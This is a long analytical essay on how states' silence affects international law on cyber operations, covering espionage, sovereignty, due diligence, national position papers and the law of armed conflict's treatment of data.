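Many governments are silent without having adopted silence as a policy. To say how international law applies to networks, a state needs international lawyers who understand networks, or engineers who can explain them to lawyers. It also needs agreement among ministries that may want different things. Diplomats may want a firm rule to cite, while the armed forces may want room to operate.

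The e-Governance Academy describes developing a national position as a process that often begins with legal experts mapping the main principles and earlier state practice, and then involves extensive coordination between agencies. Enough governments have found this difficult that other organisations now publish instructions. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, collects the experience of states that have completed a position. The CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, from the NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia and its partners, draws on roundtables with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024. It lists lack of capacity and lack of consensus among the reasons governments hold back, but also strategic omissions and the wish to stay flexible. A government may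 well have several of these reasons at once.

Technical weakness can also affect what a state wants the law to be. Sander cites Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul on the UN expert talks that collapsed in 2017, where some states opposed applying the law of countermeasures to cyberspace. Schmitt and Vihul pointed out that countries such as Cuba cannot reliably trace an attack, and so would struggle to justify their own countermeasures. Such a state would gain little from the right, and others might use it against them. Cuba objected openly, but Sander suggests that a similar concern may keep other governments from invoking international law at all.

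An innocent reason for silence does not always protect the silent state. A government that lacks the tools to detect an intrusion is reasonably safe. One that detects the intrusion but employs no lawyer who can analyse it has a weaker excuse, as Siam found over its border map. A disagreement between ministries is probably a weaker excuse still, since other states deal with one government and cannot see the disagreement. In the short run, though, such a state does not need a full national position, and a brief diplomatic note of protest would usually be enough.

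States can also share the work of drafting a position. The African Union has published a common position on behalf of its 55 members, so none of them has to draft one alone. It addresses spying, among other subjects.

### Espionage

Governments kept quiet about the legality of spying long before they had computer networks. Nearly all of them spy, and they punish foreigners who spy on them. Those criminal laws do little to settle whether spying is legal under international law, because a government can convict a foreign agent without alleging that the state that sent the agent broke an international obligation.

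According to Sander, lawyers have traditionally given one of two reasons for concluding that spying is allowed. Some hold that no rule of international law forbids it. Others accept that the acts involved, such as entering another state's territory, would normally break general rules, but say that custom has created an exception. A spying state need not justify itself if no rule forbids spying, but if it relies on an exception, someone has to prove the custom behind it.

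Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, made the best-known argument from silence. In a passage quoted on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, he argues that states copy one another's data so often, and condemn it on legal grounds so rarely, that it is implausible that these operations violate sovereignty.

Good evidence supports the second half of that claim. In the mid-2010s, hackers stole records on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, remarked that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", which is not how victims of a recognised legal wrong usually respond.

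States' reactions to Edward Snowden's leaks support the same conclusion. In 2013 Snowden leaked documents describing mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, which had affected a great many countries. Sander finds that only a small minority alleged a breach of the rules protecting states. Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and China did so, in varied and often vague terms. Sander also doubts that all the complaints were sincere, because the press reported that some of the complaining governments had done similar things. Brazil admitted that it had spied on the United States and others inside Brazil.

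The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog post answers that silence about spying does not meet the conditions for consent. Agencies "neither confirm nor deny" what they do, so the spying state is not claiming a right. Its victims often don't know they have been spied on, so they cannot be expected to protest. Other states have no particular duty to speak either, since spying is unlikely to breach an *erga omnes* obligation.

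The point about secrecy was close to decisive before 2013, but it is weaker now because any government could read about the American and British programmes in a newspaper. The lack of a claim of right is the better objection. The United States partly made such a claim in 2016, when Egan said that international law does not prohibit intelligence-gathering as such. But Sander notes that this left unexplained how the individual acts that make up cyber espionage fit with general rules, so other states still had only a partial claim to answer.

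The African Union's common position is a strong reply to the argument from acquiescence. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) reports that the position treats cyber espionage as a violation of sovereignty when it is aimed at data on servers in the target's territory, whether or not it does any harm. The position came within eight years of Egan's speech, which looks soon enough by the standards of the boundary cases. It does not prove that a prohibition exists, since most of the countries that spend the most on espionage are not members. But it is hard to maintain that states in general have accepted a practice when 55 of them have jointly called it unlawful.

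*Cyber-Espionage in International Law: Silence Speaks* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that international law does not prohibit spying, because spying is not an internationally wrongful act, but does not authorise it either, because states remain free to resist it. Governments have deliberately stayed quiet because silence leaves them free to spy. The book's account fits the older record well, though the African position now casts doubt on the claim that spying is not prohibited.

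Governments have been much more willing to discuss how surveillance affects individuals than whether it violates sovereignty. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said the American programme was a grave violation of human rights. In 2013 the UN General Assembly recognised that interception and mass data collection, including across borders, may harm the enjoyment of human rights, and called on states to review their laws. Sander attributes the difference partly to pressure from courts and campaign groups, and partly to the consequences for intelligence agencies. They can continue operating under privacy rules with better safeguards, but a strict reading of sovereignty could stop most of their foreign work.

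Sander gives *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2018), in which campaigners challenged British mass surveillance, as one example of constructive silence. The government chose not to argue that the European Convention on Human Rights failed to cover spying outside British territory, so the European Court of Human Rights could assume that it had jurisdiction and examine the programme. The court accepted bulk interception in principle and considered whether the safeguards were good enough. The government's silence helped the campaigners, but it was a litigant's decision to leave out a defence. That has little in common with a government's refusal to say what the law is, so the case is weak support for treating such a refusal as useful.

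### What ambiguity costs the silent state

The defences so far assume that silence at least serves the state that keeps it. *Jus Contra Bellum in Cyberspace and the Sound of Silence* (Leiss 2022, *Oslo Law Review*) disputes this for the law on the use of force. Governments agree that the UN Charter's ban on force applies online, but many have not said how. Leiss presumes that these governments are relying on the old idea that a sovereign state may do whatever the law does not clearly forbid, so a vaguer rule leaves it freer to act.

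Leiss has two objections to silence. First, others may read it as acquiescence, in which case the states that spoke get the interpretation they want. Second, the ban on force already exists, whether or not anyone explains it. If states reach no shared reading, the ban's meaning depends on objective factors, which for a treaty would ordinarily include the wording, context and purpose. A government that kept quiet to preserve its freedom may then face a strict reading that it did nothing to shape.

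This second objection is stronger for written rules than for disputed custom. Where states disagree about whether a rule on sovereignty exists at all, there is less text to interpret, so silence can leave the matter open for a time. The practical threat from courts is also limited, because the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have consented. But a victim can act on its own reading of the law without going to court. If it thinks an operation amounted to an armed attack, it may respond with force, and the attacker's private view of the threshold will do little to prevent that.

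In *Mind the Gap(s)* (2023), Shahaf considers whether states should clarify the "grey zones" in the law of cyber warfare. Schmitt had earlier argued that clearer rules would reduce the risk of escalation, strengthen deterrence and make relations between states more stable. Shahaf adds that unclear rules breed cynicism, because if governments can bend the law to justify whatever they have done, people trust it less and it no longer guides conduct in war. That seems plausible but hard to test, because people have many other reasons to be cynical about the laws of war.

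According to *Careful What You Wish For* (2023), an article in the *Nordic Journal of International Law*, the recent surge in government legal opinions widened the differences between states, which increased uncertainty and might even put states that comply with the law at a disadvantage against those that exploit the ambiguity. A government that breaks its silence should therefore not expect agreement to follow, though it may still have reasons of its own to speak.

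Bobenrieth and Watts give one such reason, which concerns a state's own soldiers. They describe a 2017 exercise in which an American military lawyer, less than a year out of law school, spent three weeks as the only attorney advising an army corps' operations centre, including on cyber operations. They expect real wars to look more like this because large headquarters give off electronic signals that an enemy can target, so armies will have to scatter their command posts and let junior commanders decide more.

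The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* devotes fifteen of its more than 1,200 pages to cyber operations. The cyber chapter says that the rule protecting civilians from attack covers only operations that amount to an "attack", but it gives no cyber-specific test for one. The manual implies that purely temporary or reversible effects do not qualify. Below that threshold, an army may destroy or seize enemy property only if military necessity imperatively demands it, but the manual does not explain whether locking an enemy out of its own data is a seizure.

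A government could settle such questions in classified guidance without publishing the answers. Bobenrieth and Watts want them published because they think clear American opinio juris would also serve the country's diplomatic interests. Clarity matters to allies too, since they fight together. NATO left a definition of cyber "attack" out of a recent joint publication because its members could not agree on one.

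Bobenrieth and Watts think the cyber chapter of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual was perhaps right for 2015, when there was little state practice to go on, and that the Pentagon was wise to leave most interpretations for later. The Pentagon has since reissued the manual three times without substantively changing that chapter.

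## What silence did to the law on cyber operations

While most governments put off interpreting the law, private experts and a few outspoken states offered their own interpretations, and the results differed from rule to rule. The longest dispute concerns sovereignty. The CCDCOE's online toolkit takes its definition from a 1928 arbitration, which described sovereignty as a state's exclusive right to exercise state functions in its territory. Lawyers generally agree that this right extends to computers on a state's soil, but disagree about whether a foreign cyber operation is unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty, or only if it also breaks some narrower rule.

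Of the narrower rules, the ban on force covers only very serious operations, and the ban on intervention covers only coercion, meaning pressure on a state over decisions that are its own to make. According to Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, part of the appeal of a sovereignty rule is that it avoids the problem of coercion. WannaCry, for example, disrupted British hospitals, but as ransomware it was not meant to change British health policy, so on the conventional reading it was not an intervention.

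### Sovereignty as a rule or a principle

Under *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Michael Schmitt, the project's director, explains in *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) that the experts recognised two kinds of violation. The first is an operation that causes damage, injury or a fairly permanent loss of functionality on the target state's territory, whether the computers are public or private. The second is an operation that interferes with or takes over a function that belongs only to a government, even if it causes no damage. For example, police who remotely search a database in another country are doing work that only the local authorities may do there.

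In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Vihul (2017) defended the rule as existing law. They acknowledged that some states had hesitated to confirm it in UN talks, and suggested that these states valued freedom to operate more than the protection the rule would give them. In *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Corn and Taylor (2017) warned against the "overly simplistic" idea that any harmful act on another state's territory breaches international law. Gary Corn was then the senior military lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor had been a senior Pentagon lawyer, but both wrote in a personal capacity.

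The two sides were closer than this suggests, since Schmitt and Vihul also accepted that some cyber effects do not violate sovereignty. They differed mainly on where to start. If a general rule already applies, states only have to argue about its threshold. Otherwise, someone must first prove that a rule exists from states' cyber practice, and there was very little of it.

In May 2018 the British Attorney General denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break, and governments joined what had been an argument among lawyers. Britain sees sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, such as the bans on force and intervention. The Dutch foreign ministry replied in July 2019 that respect for other countries' sovereignty is "an obligation in its own right". France claimed the same year that any cyberattack on French digital systems, or any effect that another state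 produces on French territory by digital means, breaches its sovereignty. Switzerland, Austria and the Czech Republic backed a rule of sovereignty at UN talks in February 2020. Britain had to add a reservation when NATO members reaffirmed the rule later that year, according to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, which also lists Germany and Canada among the states that explicitly rejected the British view. Brazil called sovereignty a "standalone rule" in 2021.

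Britain's open objection therefore produced clear statements of *opinio juris*, which years of silence had not. They came in less than two years, from governments that might otherwise have kept waiting.

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, gives the line-up as of July 2026:

| Position | Who holds it | When a remote operation violates sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | France, the African Union, Austria | On any unauthorised access |
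| Rule with a threshold | Japan and most Western states | On physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions |
| No separate rule yet | United Kingdom | Never, unless it breaks another rule such as non-intervention |
| Uncommitted | United States | Left open; an operation may break international law "in certain circumstances" |

China and Russia also invoke sovereignty, largely to justify controlling networks at home, while other states often accuse them of breaking into networks abroad. Kurosaki argues that this inconsistency does not weaken the rule, because they deny the intrusions rather than claim a right to carry them out.

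The evidence does not seem to support Kurosaki's further view that it is getting hard to describe the strict version as anything other than the emerging customary rule. A 2026 survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the CCDCOE, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that most allies accepted a sovereignty rule, but that most would probably not treat an operation with negligible effects as a breach. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* commits the government to judging case by case, because the scope of the rule needs more state practice and opinio juris. Although Britain dissents and the United States is holding back, there is now broad support for some rule on sovereignty, but much less for the claim that merely opening a foreign server breaks it.

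### Paul Ney's use of silence

On 2 March 2020, Paul Ney, the General Counsel of the US Defense Department, addressed Cyber Command's annual legal conference. Just Security's *The Defense Department's Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* called the speech the most significant public statement on the subject by a Trump administration official until then.

Ney (2020), in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, applied the usual test of practice and opinio juris to cyber operations conducted on another state's territory without its consent that are neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention. The Defense Department believed that there was not enough consistent practice, followed out of legal obligation, to conclude that custom generally prohibits these operations. Ney added that because of many states' "public silence in the face of countless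 publicly known cyber intrusions", one could not conclude that states agreed that international law prohibits all such operations.

Ney claimed only that the states' silence did not prove a prohibition, not that the silent states had consented. So far this is sound, because anyone who asserts a customary rule has to prove it. The permission comes from a further step, the presumption that states may do whatever no rule forbids. Lawyers trace this presumption to the *Lotus* judgment. Bruno Simma, a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 2010 that it reflects "an old, tired view of international law". Under the presumption, states are free to act if no prohibition is proven. The demanding conditions for acquiescence don't apply, because no other state has to agree.

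The argument has limits, because Ney's sentence about silence concerns a ban on "all such operations", which is broader than the Tallinn rule. Silence could defeat the broad ban without defeating a narrower one. Ney also said there did not appear to be a rule that every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace "necessarily" breaks international law, and that the department was still studying the subject. Schmitt points out that supporters of a sovereignty rule could accept the first point too. Yet Ney said the department's view "shares similarities" with the British one, so his speech was rather ambiguous, like the silence of other states that it relied on.

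A more basic problem is that Ney looked for a rule specifically prohibiting unwelcome cyber operations. If an older rule on sovereignty already covers some of them, a state that wants an exception must show that one exists, and silence no longer helps it much.

Ney was more cautious about intervention, on which governments had said more. He said Pentagon lawyers had to "tread carefully" even if only a few states had publicly said that a proposed operation would be a prohibited intervention. A few public statements could evidently restrain American planners, at least in legal review.

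In 2018 the Pentagon had adopted a strategy of "defending forward", or disrupting malicious activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict. Such operations could sometimes qualify as countermeasures, but Ney thought lawyers often could not establish in time both that the original activity was unlawful and which state was responsible. In those cases an operation on foreign networks had to be lawful without being justified as a countermeasure. Ney said that the department had applied its view in legal reviews of military cyber operations "to date", so other governments' silence had probably already helped American operations pass legal review.

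The speech also gave states that disagreed with it a better reason to say so. Azaria thinks other states must answer a definite claim, and a published legal view comes much closer to one than a secret intrusion does. The African Union's common position is the largest reply so far.

### Due diligence

Suppose criminals in one country use servers there to attack hospitals in another, and the second country's government asks the first to stop them. Due diligence is the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. If this duty applies to computer networks, the first government must take whatever steps are feasible; otherwise, helping is voluntary.

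The usual authority is the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters badly damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania should have warned the ships, and referred to every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Schmitt treats this obligation as a general rule that already covers cyber operations. On his account, it applies only to operations that affect another state's legal rights and have serious consequences, and it does not require a government to prevent attacks in advance.

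Kenny (2023) disagrees with that reading, arguing that due diligence is a standard attached to particular rules, so it cannot be carried from one field to another. In *Corfu Channel* it was attached to the right of ships to pass through coastal waters, and in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, to a river treaty and environmental law. When the court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, it expressly declined to set a standard for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. A binding cyber duty would therefore need its own practice and opinio juris, and Kenny finds too little of either.

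Kenny's strongest evidence is what states said in the consensus reports of the UN expert groups, which listed due diligence as a voluntary, non-binding norm. Schmitt explains that label as a fallback, used because the experts could not agree to call the duty binding. Both accounts can be true. The label is good evidence that states in general did not accept a binding cyber duty in 2015, but weak evidence that each of them rejected one.

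Opinion has since moved towards a binding duty. The Netherlands and France accepted one in 2019, and Schmitt also counts Germany, Estonia, Finland, South Korea and Spain as supporters. Australia stated the duty in binding terms but used "should" when listing what it requires. According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO allies now regard the duty as binding, while Britain and the United States hold that it is not yet binding in cyberspace. This weakens Kenny's conclusion for the allies, but a general customary rule would need support beyond NATO. According to the survey, silence on an issue does not signal agreement.

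Kenny also observes that scholarly debate has influenced some national positions. That may be so, but a government's statement of what the law requires counts as opinio juris even if the idea came from a scholar.

### Norms and manuals in place of rules

In 2015 the UN expert group recommended eleven voluntary norms, including due diligence. The list is central to Mačák's *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), which argued that states had retreated from making law and fallen back on the ambiguous word "norms" instead of developing binding rules. At first, states showed little commitment even to the norms. At a summit in September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents "welcomed" the group's report but did not undertake to follow any of the norms. Five years later Ney called the norms important political commitments, but admitted that applying them to tactical operations "remains a work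 in progress".

It is hard to show that the norms displaced rules that would otherwise have existed. France proposed an international charter for the internet in 1996, and China and Russia submitted codes of conduct in 2011 and 2015, but none attracted much support. Without the eleven norms, states might have had nothing. The case for displacement is strongest where a norm repeats something that was arguably law already. A victim state that relies on *Corfu Channel* can now expect the answer that states agreed in 2015 to make due diligence voluntary, which is essentially Kenny's argument.

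Mačák also thought that norms could be a stage on the way to law. Governments adopted non-binding measures to protect Antarctica's environment in the 1960s and 1970s, and many of these became binding through a protocol of 1991. The first nuclear power plant opened in 1954, but states relied on voluntary safety standards until they concluded conventions in the 1980s and 1990s. These examples are encouraging, but the process took decades in both cases, which is too slow when a rule is needed soon.

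Private bodies also proposed rules where states had been silent. Microsoft proposed six norms for governments in 2014 and another six for the technology industry in 2016, and in 2017 it called for a treaty it named a Digital Geneva Convention. The *Tallinn Manual* had more influence because it was written as law. It grew from 95 rules in the first edition to 154 in the second, which added subjects such as state responsibility and human rights. Its experts said they were only interpreting existing law, but Mačák found many of their positions so detailed and novel that it was hard to tell whether they were interpreting rules or developing them.

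Ney said that such manuals do not create international law, "which only states can make". He was right, but the experts had a good deal of control over the questions states answered. When the Dutch government explained how it would recognise a use of force, it referred to factors in the manual. The Czech test for sovereignty repeats the manual's language about inherently governmental functions. Even disagreement tends to start from the Tallinn Manual. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, for example, presents the African Union's position as a rejection of the manual's approach.

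Stuxnet shows how far expert opinion could go beyond what governments had said. All of the Tallinn experts considered the operation a use of force. Mačák wrote in 2017 that no state had ever described a cyber operation that way. Iran's foreign minister had called the attacks on its nuclear facilities "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the principles of the UN Charter, but not a use of force.

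### Do older rules already cover cyber operations?

The best objection to blaming silence is that cyber operations may not need rules of their own. Drafters finished the UN Charter while the atomic bomb was still secret, and its articles on force do not mention nuclear weapons. But the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that those articles apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. The UN Human Rights Council has also affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. If sovereignty and due diligence likewise apply whatever the technology, states lost little by failing to restate them for computers.

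Unlike the Charter, which is a treaty with words that a court can interpret, custom has no text, and lawyers disagree about how to extend it. Some would look to a rule's purpose. For instance, custom requires a state to protect foreign investors' property from physical violence, and since data can now be worth more than buildings, one could argue that the duty should cover hacking too. But this reasoning bypasses state practice and opinio juris, which, according to the International Law Commission, determine what a customary rule contains as well as whether it exists. The Commission does allow lawyers to deduce a specific rule from a more general one, but only with caution and only if the general rule rests on accepted practice.

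A method that respects this test would have four steps:

1. Find the practice and opinio juris that created the older rule, without relying on a later summary of it.
2. Work out how general the accepted rule was, and which features of the conduct mattered to states, such as physical entry, damage or the taking over of official functions.
3. Ask whether the cyber operation has those features.
4. Check whether states have since treated such operations differently, either by accepting an exception or by extending the rule.

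The ban on the use of force is fairly easy to apply to cyber operations. It was about destruction and injury, so it covers code that wrecks a power station, and governments agree that it applies online.

The rule of sovereignty applies more clearly to some cyber operations than to others. An agent who secretly enters a country and plants malware in a ministry commits a traditional physical intrusion. Code sent from abroad that destroys machinery involves no entry, but it causes physical damage on the territory, so the rule needs only a small extension to cover it. Copying files from abroad involves neither entry nor damage, and general ideas about sovereignty cannot settle whether the rule prohibits it. For example, a foreign aircraft needs permission to fly over a country, but a satellite does not. The status of remote copying therefore depends largely on what states have said and done about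 networks, so their silence matters most in this case.

Whether due diligence applies to cyber operations depends on the second step. If *Corfu Channel* applied a general duty about territory, that duty covers servers without further proof. Further proof would be needed if Kenny is right that the duty belonged to a narrower rule about shipping.

Traditionally, only the injured state may take countermeasures. In 2019 Estonia's president claimed that other states may take them on the injured state's behalf after a cyber operation. The International Law Commission had described practice of that kind as embryonic, and France openly disagreed with Estonia. Allowing states to help a country that cannot defend itself may be a good idea, but the rule needs new practice and opinio juris before it becomes custom.

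### What silence still damaged

If older rules do apply to cyber operations, silence did not leave cyberspace lawless, and Ney's argument works only for operations those rules don't cover. But silence still left the boundaries of those rules uncertain.

That uncertainty affects what a victim state may do. Schmitt argues that Russia exploited unclear rules on sovereignty and intervention when it interfered in the 2016 American election, and that this hampered the American response. A government that cannot show illegality cannot justify countermeasures, and must rely on lawful measures such as sanctions, or on rare pleas such as necessity. It may also misjudge whether an operation was illegal, as Egan warned, and both sides can then escalate while believing that they are enforcing the law.

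A newer example is the theft of AI model weights, the numerical values that a system acquires in training and needs to run. As Kurosaki explains, a foreign agency could copy them and leave the original system working perfectly. This probably does not violate sovereignty under the threshold test, because it causes no physical damage or loss of functionality. It is even harder to call unlawful under Britain's non-intervention approach, because the theft does not force the government to change any decision. The strict rule would cover it, but Britain does not accept that rule and the United States has not committed itself to one.

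Older customary law offers little help with the theft of AI model weights, since the closest precedent is espionage. The United States placed export controls on advanced model weights to protect national security, in a rule it rescinded in May 2025. It has not said whether a foreign state that copies such weights breaks international law.

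## Whether published national positions ended the silence

In 2017 Mačák described states as extremely reluctant to commit themselves on disputed legal questions about cyber operations. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published a national position, an official statement of how the state thinks international law applies to such operations. Two regional organisations had also issued positions on behalf of their members. Mačák's description still fits fairly well what governments say after an intrusion into their networks, though it no longer fits their statements about the law in general.

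### Who has published a position

The total of 36 comes from *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for UNIDIR. *Manuel relatif à l’élaboration d’une position nationale sur le droit international* (Mačák, Dias and Kasper, 2025), the French edition of the CCDCOE's handbook, counted 33 around mid-2025. That September, Agnes Kasper told the Council of Europe's legal advisers that the number had reached 35. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea had released positions between those two counts, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025). New Zealand already had one from 2020, so the other two would account for the rise from 33 to 35.

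The number of published national positions depends on what counts as one. Mačák and colleagues include a document only if a state body issued it publicly, anyone can find it in writing, and it takes specific legal views. A minister's speech can qualify, but a general promise to respect international law does not. They also point out that a state without a position may still have spoken in UN meetings.

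The African Union adopted its common position in 2024, and the European Union followed with a declaration that November. Kasper counted more than 100 countries by adding the members of both unions to the states with positions of their own. This is the most generous way to count, because a common document contains only what all the members could accept. The African governments left out diplomatic immunities, the lawfulness of countermeasures and the plea of necessity because they disagreed on them. So 55 states have taken a strict view of what violates sovereignty without saying whether the victim may take countermeasures. They did present their view of sovereignty as binding. In a paragraph reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*, they describe refraining from the wrongful acts listed in the document as an obligation.

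NATO members' record is uneven, even though the alliance has its own cyber law centre. According to ComplexDiscovery, 17 of the 32 allies had published their own position as of early 2026, and ten more had only the EU declaration. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had neither.

Perhaps ninety countries have no position of their own and are not covered by a regional one. The two regional documents cover Africa and most of Europe, so most of these countries must be in Asia, the Middle East, the Americas and the Pacific. Talita Dias, who co-wrote the handbook, says in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* that the vast majority of national positions come from the Global North. Exceptions include Brazil, Costa Rica, Pakistan and Cuba.

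### What drew governments out

The United States began giving speeches on the subject in 2012, but Kasper dates the clear trend towards publishing national positions to about 2018 and 2019. One cause was probably the British speech of 2018 on sovereignty, which other governments wanted to answer. Another was that the UN General Assembly, when it set up a new expert group to begin work in 2019, required the group's report to include an annex of written national contributions on how international law applies. The UN published these contributions in 2021, including those from Brazil, Romania, Russia and Singapore. States outside the expert group could speak in a separate working group open to every UN member.

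Inviting states to explain their legal views does not always work, as Duncan Hollis found when he ran a project to get members of the Organization of American States (OAS) to do so. He reported the results in the Inter-American Juridical Committee's *International Law and State Cyber Operations* (2020). The project's questionnaire, sent in February 2019, asked, for example, whether a cyber operation could count as a use of force without causing violent effects, and when a state is responsible for hackers who do not work for it.

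Nine of more than thirty governments replied. Seven gave substantive answers, while the United States referred Hollis to its earlier statements and Brazil said it would deal with the subject in the UN expert group, which its ambassador was chairing. The committee extended the deadline to June 2020 but received no more replies. Bolivia's answer came from an inspector general's office in the armed forces, Guatemala's from a vice-minister of the interior, and Costa Rica's from a criminal appeals court. Some governments seem not to have settled yet which office was responsible for the subject.

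Hollis then held an informal discussion of nearly three hours with legal representatives of 16 member states, on the understanding that nobody would identify the speakers. One participant said, "we are not quite there yet". Several said that their governments lacked expertise or had experts scattered across different ministries. Some did not want to be drawn into the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China. Tracing attackers was another difficulty. Hollis also reported that some states were reluctant to say what the law prohibits because they wanted to remain free to conduct cyber operations themselves.

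Costa Rica's foreign ministry published a detailed position in 2023, and Colombia published one in 2025. Nothing shows that the OAS project was responsible. But Costa Rica went from a court's reply to a full ministry paper in four years, which suggests that at least some of the earlier silence was due to positions still being developed.

The handbook appeared in 2025, too late to explain most of the positions, but it is more useful as evidence of motives. Seventy-seven officials, from states with and without published positions, took part in the closed roundtables behind it. Mačák and colleagues could ask them about motives that Efrony and Shany had to infer from states' conduct.

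### Why governments speak or hold back

Several officials worried that other states would take their silence for agreement on questions such as sovereignty and the use of force. The doctrine of acquiescence is narrower than this fear implies, but the fear seems to have had an effect anyway. Small states had a particular reason to speak, because they are arguably more exposed to foreign interference and larger powers usually dominate the discussion. Kasper told the Council of Europe advisers that participants also worried about private bodies and the Global North setting the terms. One participant wanted many states to speak "so the minority of voices are not perceived as the majority".

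Governments also hope to influence how others behave. Australia, Canada and France have said that clearer positions reduce the risk that states will misjudge one another, as Egan argued in 2016. Estonia suggested that explaining how it views and responds to cyber operations might deter them. Iran went further and promised firm consequences for violations, though Mačák and colleagues describe this tone as exceptional.

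Writing a national position also has domestic benefits. The foreign ministry, the armed forces and the police have to work out who would do what in a crisis, and officials may discover that they disagree. A government can get these benefits without publishing the position, so some silent states may already have a settled view.

Officials often cited lack of capacity to explain why states hold back. A country that has not suffered a major attack may also have more urgent priorities. Other reasons were more calculated. A government may wait for others to reveal their views first, or leave out sensitive questions such as when a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack. Its military and intelligence agencies may prefer the grey zone they already work in.

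This is good evidence that some states stay silent for strategic reasons and some for innocent ones, but weaker evidence of how common each is. Mačák and colleagues name lack of capacity as a main reason throughout, but pair it with lack of awareness in one place and lack of political will in another. Elsewhere they say that the wish to keep ambiguity and operational flexibility explains much of the hesitation. The sample also probably leans towards willing governments, since a state determined to stay silent has little reason to attend a workshop on drafting a position. If so, lack of capacity explains less of the silence than the roundtables suggest.

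### What the positions settled

Most of the roundtable participants agreed that national positions have some legal weight. Their statements about custom are fairly clearly opinio juris, and Poland has said that publishing positions "offers an opportunity to develop customary law". It is much more doubtful that the same document can also count as state practice. If it could, governments could supply both elements of custom by writing a single paper. Mačák and colleagues found very few passages in which a government describes what it actually does. In one, France reports that most of its military cyber operations in armed conflict collect information, and so do not meet the definition of an attack.

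According to Mačák and colleagues, there are also still too few positions to support a new general custom, even if one treated them as practice. They reach a similar conclusion about treaties, because the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions each have more than 150 parties and a few dozen governments cannot settle their meaning for everyone.

The roundtable participants were divided on whether a state must respond when others publish views it dislikes. Azaria's test requires a claim to be definite and consistently held. A published position can be definite, but some participants called these papers "living documents" that governments would go on revising, which makes it harder to treat a first edition as a consistently held claim. For now, a state's silence about other states' positions is probably weak evidence that it accepts them, though it could become stronger evidence if the same claim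 appears in one position after another for many years. Officials generally agreed that it is prudent for a state to answer a view it thinks wrong, whether or not the law requires it.

NATO allies agree on some basic questions in their published positions. According to ComplexDiscovery, they judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its effects, and agree that tampering with an election can be a prohibited intervention. None calls for a new treaty. The United States differs from most of them in treating every use of force as an armed attack, which would permit self-defence. Richard Visek, then the State Department's acting legal adviser, acknowledged in 2024 that many states reserve the term "armed attack" for graver uses of force.

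The law of armed conflict shows how quickly the answers run out as the questions become more specific. A treaty of 1977 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. If an operation is an attack, the army must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and take precautions to reduce it. Biggio and Kastelic went through the published positions to see who had said whether disabling a system without breaking it is an attack, and whether data is an "object" that the law protects. Their figures look like this:

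| What the state has done | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Published a national position | 36 |
| Included a view on the law of armed conflict | 32 |
| Mentioned the notion of attack | 24 |
| Taken a side on what counts as an attack | 18 |
| Addressed whether data is an object | 11 |
| Taken a side on whether data is an object | 9 |

Of the 18 states that took a side on what counts as an attack, 12 favour a broad reading and six a narrow one that requires physical harm. The broad readings vary. Japan gives the example of disabling medical institutions, while Costa Rica thinks that encrypting data with ransomware could be enough. Seven states treat data as an object and two do not.

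The narrow camp may have fewer than six members, or be less united than it appears. Biggio and Kastelic say that some of these positions are only indirectly narrow. Britain, Denmark and the Czech Republic, for instance, compare the effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional weapons, so it is unclear whether they would count a hospital computer that is undamaged but no longer works. Israel has said more precisely that it would count a loss of function only if that was expected to lead to physical damage, as when cutting the power to a military airfield causes an aircraft to crash.

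Biggio and Kastelic use a hypothetical case to show what depends on the answer. An army plans to send data-wiping malware into a power grid's control system. The grid supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing civilian social security records. The planners expect to delete data without damaging any equipment.

On the narrow reading, this is not an attack. The commander must still take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh the lost records against the military gain. The broad reading requires that weighing, and it would forbid a wiper that spreads uncontrollably through military and civilian data. It may also require the army to use malware instead of bombing the building if wiping the military data would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

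The UN working group that met from 2021 finished in July 2025 without closing these gaps. Biggio and Kastelic found that its final report's discussion of how the law of armed conflict applies went no further than acknowledging that more states had expressed an opinion. The group also "strongly encouraged" states to publish national positions.

A permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026. Its mandate is to keep studying how international law applies and to consider whether there are gaps and whether states need additional binding obligations. States disagree sharply on the last question. Russia and Cuba have used their positions to call for a new binding convention, while several European governments see no need for one.

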